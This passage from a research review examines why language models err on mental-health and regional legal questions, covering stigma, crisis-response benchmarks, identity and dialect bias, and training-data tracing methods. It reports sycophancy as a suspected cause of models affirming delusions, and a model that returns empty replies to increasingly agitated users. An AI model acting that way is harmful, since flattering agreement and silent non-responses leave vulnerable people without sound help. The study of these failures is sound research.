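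Newer models still show stigma. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, extended the survey to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and had each model write out its reasoning. The reasoning contained substantially more stigma than the final answers. For example, one model accepted a woman with depression as a family member because her illness was treatable, which implies it might reject someone with a chronic illness. The researchers found no reasoning that treated mental illness as a moral failing or as hopeless, although their questions may not have been suited to eliciting it.

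Filters could contribute to stigma in models by removing patients' blogs while keeping crime reports and clinical descriptions. But the survey was created because many people hold these attitudes, so the unfiltered web must contain them too. A model trained on all of it might be just as prejudiced. Moore and colleagues suspect that models' errors in responding to delusions come from sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that fine-tuning can strengthen.

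*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against missing knowledge as the explanation for models' errors about mental health. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages for 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and listed what a good final reply should do in each. The best of 25 models met 88.4% of these criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. The median model did well at recognising a crisis (82.5%) and avoiding harmful content (94.5%), but badly at calming the situation (46.0%).

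Rein and colleagues then showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, one that failed a criterion and one that met it. In cases that made up 85% of the lost score, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion when told the criterion, but did not choose it when asked only which reply was better. Cases where the model could not tell the replies apart made up only 4%. The models therefore seem able to recognize what the clinicians wanted but to have different standards for a good reply. Those standards could come from fine-tuning or from the original training text. Style also played a part, since models chose the better reply more often when another model had written it.

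### The same model with different safety rules

In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues from RAND and other institutions compared chatbots' public websites with direct access for software developers, which usually has fewer safety rules. For *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026), they sent 30 suicide-related questions to five models 100 times by each route. The models directly answered the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer 24.8% of the time through developer access and 4.6% of the time on the public websites.

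If both routes use the same model, the training data is the same, so pretraining filters can't explain this fivefold difference. The difference probably comes from instructions and checks that companies add to their websites, although web search or other settings could contribute.

Safety rules can also cause failures. Rein and colleagues describe a model that returned no text in 7.5% of their conversations. It did so in 34.2% of those where the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. Someone who saw only the missing responses might wrongly conclude that the model had too little training text about distress.

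### Users who mention an identity or write in dialect

In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White", to the start of real posts about distress or suicidal thoughts. They then compared six models' replies to posts that differed only in that sentence. Each model's rates of recognising suicide risk and suggesting a crisis service differed by less than 2% between marginalised and majority identities.

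The explanations for the distress differed more. In replies to one set of posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash presented the user's identity as a cause 8.7% of the time for marginalised groups and 0.3% for majority groups, although the posts did not make that connection. The rate for immigrants was 34%. In one pair of replies, one cited "financial worries" where the other cited "your immigration status".

*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, 2026) found a similar pattern in 450 ChatGPT answers to counselling questions. Mentioning an LGBTQIA+ identity hardly changed how complete or supportive the answers were, but it led to more unsupported assumptions.

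A model could learn these associations from accurate research, because discrimination harms mental health. The error is applying a finding about a group to a person who has said nothing about discrimination. Filters may make this worse if they keep research about immigrants but remove immigrants' own posts about work, grief or money. Goel and colleagues reduced the error without changing the training data. They gave the models instructions written in consultation with a clinician, and the share of replies that blamed a marginalised identity fell from 1.9% to 0.3% on one set of posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% on the other. The models also mentioned identity less often overall, which may remove some useful support.

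For dialect, fine-tuning is a strong alternative explanation to filtering. During fine-tuning, developers often use a reward model to score a chatbot's replies, and the chatbot learns to write replies that score well. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately for African American Language than for White Mainstream English, and often gave the dialect lower scores. A chatbot could therefore learn to avoid the dialect even if its pretraining data contained plenty of it.

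Fine-tuning may also hide a bias without removing it. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning discourages openly racist language but leaves stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing. Neither study tested whether people who write in the dialect get worse legal or mental-health advice.

### Connecting an answer to training data

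Researchers have three main ways to link a model's errors to its data. The simplest is to count how many training pages state each fact and check whether accuracy rises with the count. Curran and colleagues cite earlier work that found more errors about people and things that appear rarely in training data. As a rough substitute for a count, they used a jurisdiction's population, and Dahl and colleagues used the number of times other cases cite a decision. No one seems to have counted the training pages behind answers about law or mental health. Even a strong correlation might not mean that rarity causes the errors, because rare facts may also be newer or more complicated.

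The second method traces an answer to particular documents. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's models, whose training data are public. It searches an index of the training text for the longest passages that match the answer word for word, then ranks the documents that contain them. If a model gives an outdated notice period, the tool might find an old web page with the same sentence. This would suggest that the error came from outdated text in the training data rather than from missing text, though a match does not prove that the model learned the sentence from that page.

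Small changes in wording can make the search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with the variables renamed. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens but much worse than another method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match. A different party name or section number would have the same effect in a legal answer. The tool also searches only the text kept after filtering, so finding removed pages would require a similar search of the original crawl.

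The third method is to ablate the filter, which is the only direct test of whether it causes these errors. Researchers have run such ablations for medicine, but apparently not for the law of a single jurisdiction, stigma, or replies to people in crisis.

OLMo-2-32b, another Allen Institute model, is a good candidate for such a test. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), Judd and colleagues found in 2025 that the model became less likely to invite further conversation as a user showed more signs of suicide risk. The institute has released versions from before and after fine-tuning, so researchers could check which of them behave this way. If the behaviour appears only after fine-tuning, a pretraining filter is unlikely to be the main cause.

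### A tenancy question in Sydney

In Curran and colleagues' study, the models cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales 32 times and made an error every time. They cited Australia's federal Fair Work Act, which covers employment, 33 times and made 13 errors. The tenancy law applies in a state of about 8 million people, while the employment law applies throughout the country and probably has many more pages written about it.

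Tenancy pages probably fall under Home & Hobbies, and employment pages under Finance & Business. FineWeb-Edu's open classifier keeps about 7% of each topic, so a similar filter would not explain the gap between tenancy and employment. DCLM's open classifier keeps 6% of Home & Hobbies and 11% of Finance & Business, which could explain part of it. However, these rates cover whole topics, and the filters behind the commercial models are unknown.

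A researcher could ask an open model the same questions with and without the relevant section of the Act in the prompt. If the model still gets them wrong when the section is included, missing information can't be the only problem. Testing a version from before fine-tuning would show whether that version could state the rule correctly.

The next step would be to count pages that correctly state a rule, such as a notice period, before and after filtering. If *N* pages state it in the crawl and the retention rate is *r*, then *n* = *N* × *r* pages remain. For California (C) and New South Wales (W),

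*n*_C / *n*_W = (*N*_C / *N*_W) × (*r*_C / *r*_W)

Suppose the crawl has 40,000 pages with the Californian rule and 2,000 with the Australian one, and the filters keep 10% of the Californian pages and 5% of the Australian pages. That leaves 4,000 Californian pages and 100 Australian ones. The ratio was already 20 to 1 because Australian pages were scarcer, and filtering doubled it to 40 to 1.

Page counts do not show whether the missing pages would have helped. To test this, the researcher could train four copies of a model on the same amount of text, replacing a little of the general text for three of them. The table shows the expected accuracy on New South Wales tenancy law under each explanation.

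| Training text | If filtering is the cause | If scarcity is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Usual filtered text | Low | Low |
| With rejected pages on New South Wales tenancy law | Higher | Little change |
| With the same amount of other rejected text | Little change | Little change |
| With new text on New South Wales tenancy law from outside the crawl | Higher | Higher |

The researcher needs the third copy because rejected pages might improve or harm a model for reasons unrelated to tenancy law. Training each copy from the start would be expensive, but they could change only the last part of pretraining, as Essential AI did with medical text.

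Scarcity and filtering can also work together. Suppose a filter keeps 5% of the pages from each place, leaving 2,000 for California and 100 for New South Wales, and a model needs about 500 to learn a rule reliably. The model would learn both rules from the unfiltered crawl but only California's from the filtered text. Under the formula, the whole gap would count as scarcity because the retention rates are equal. The training experiment would show that filtering also mattered, because restoring the rejected pages would improve the answers about New South Wales.
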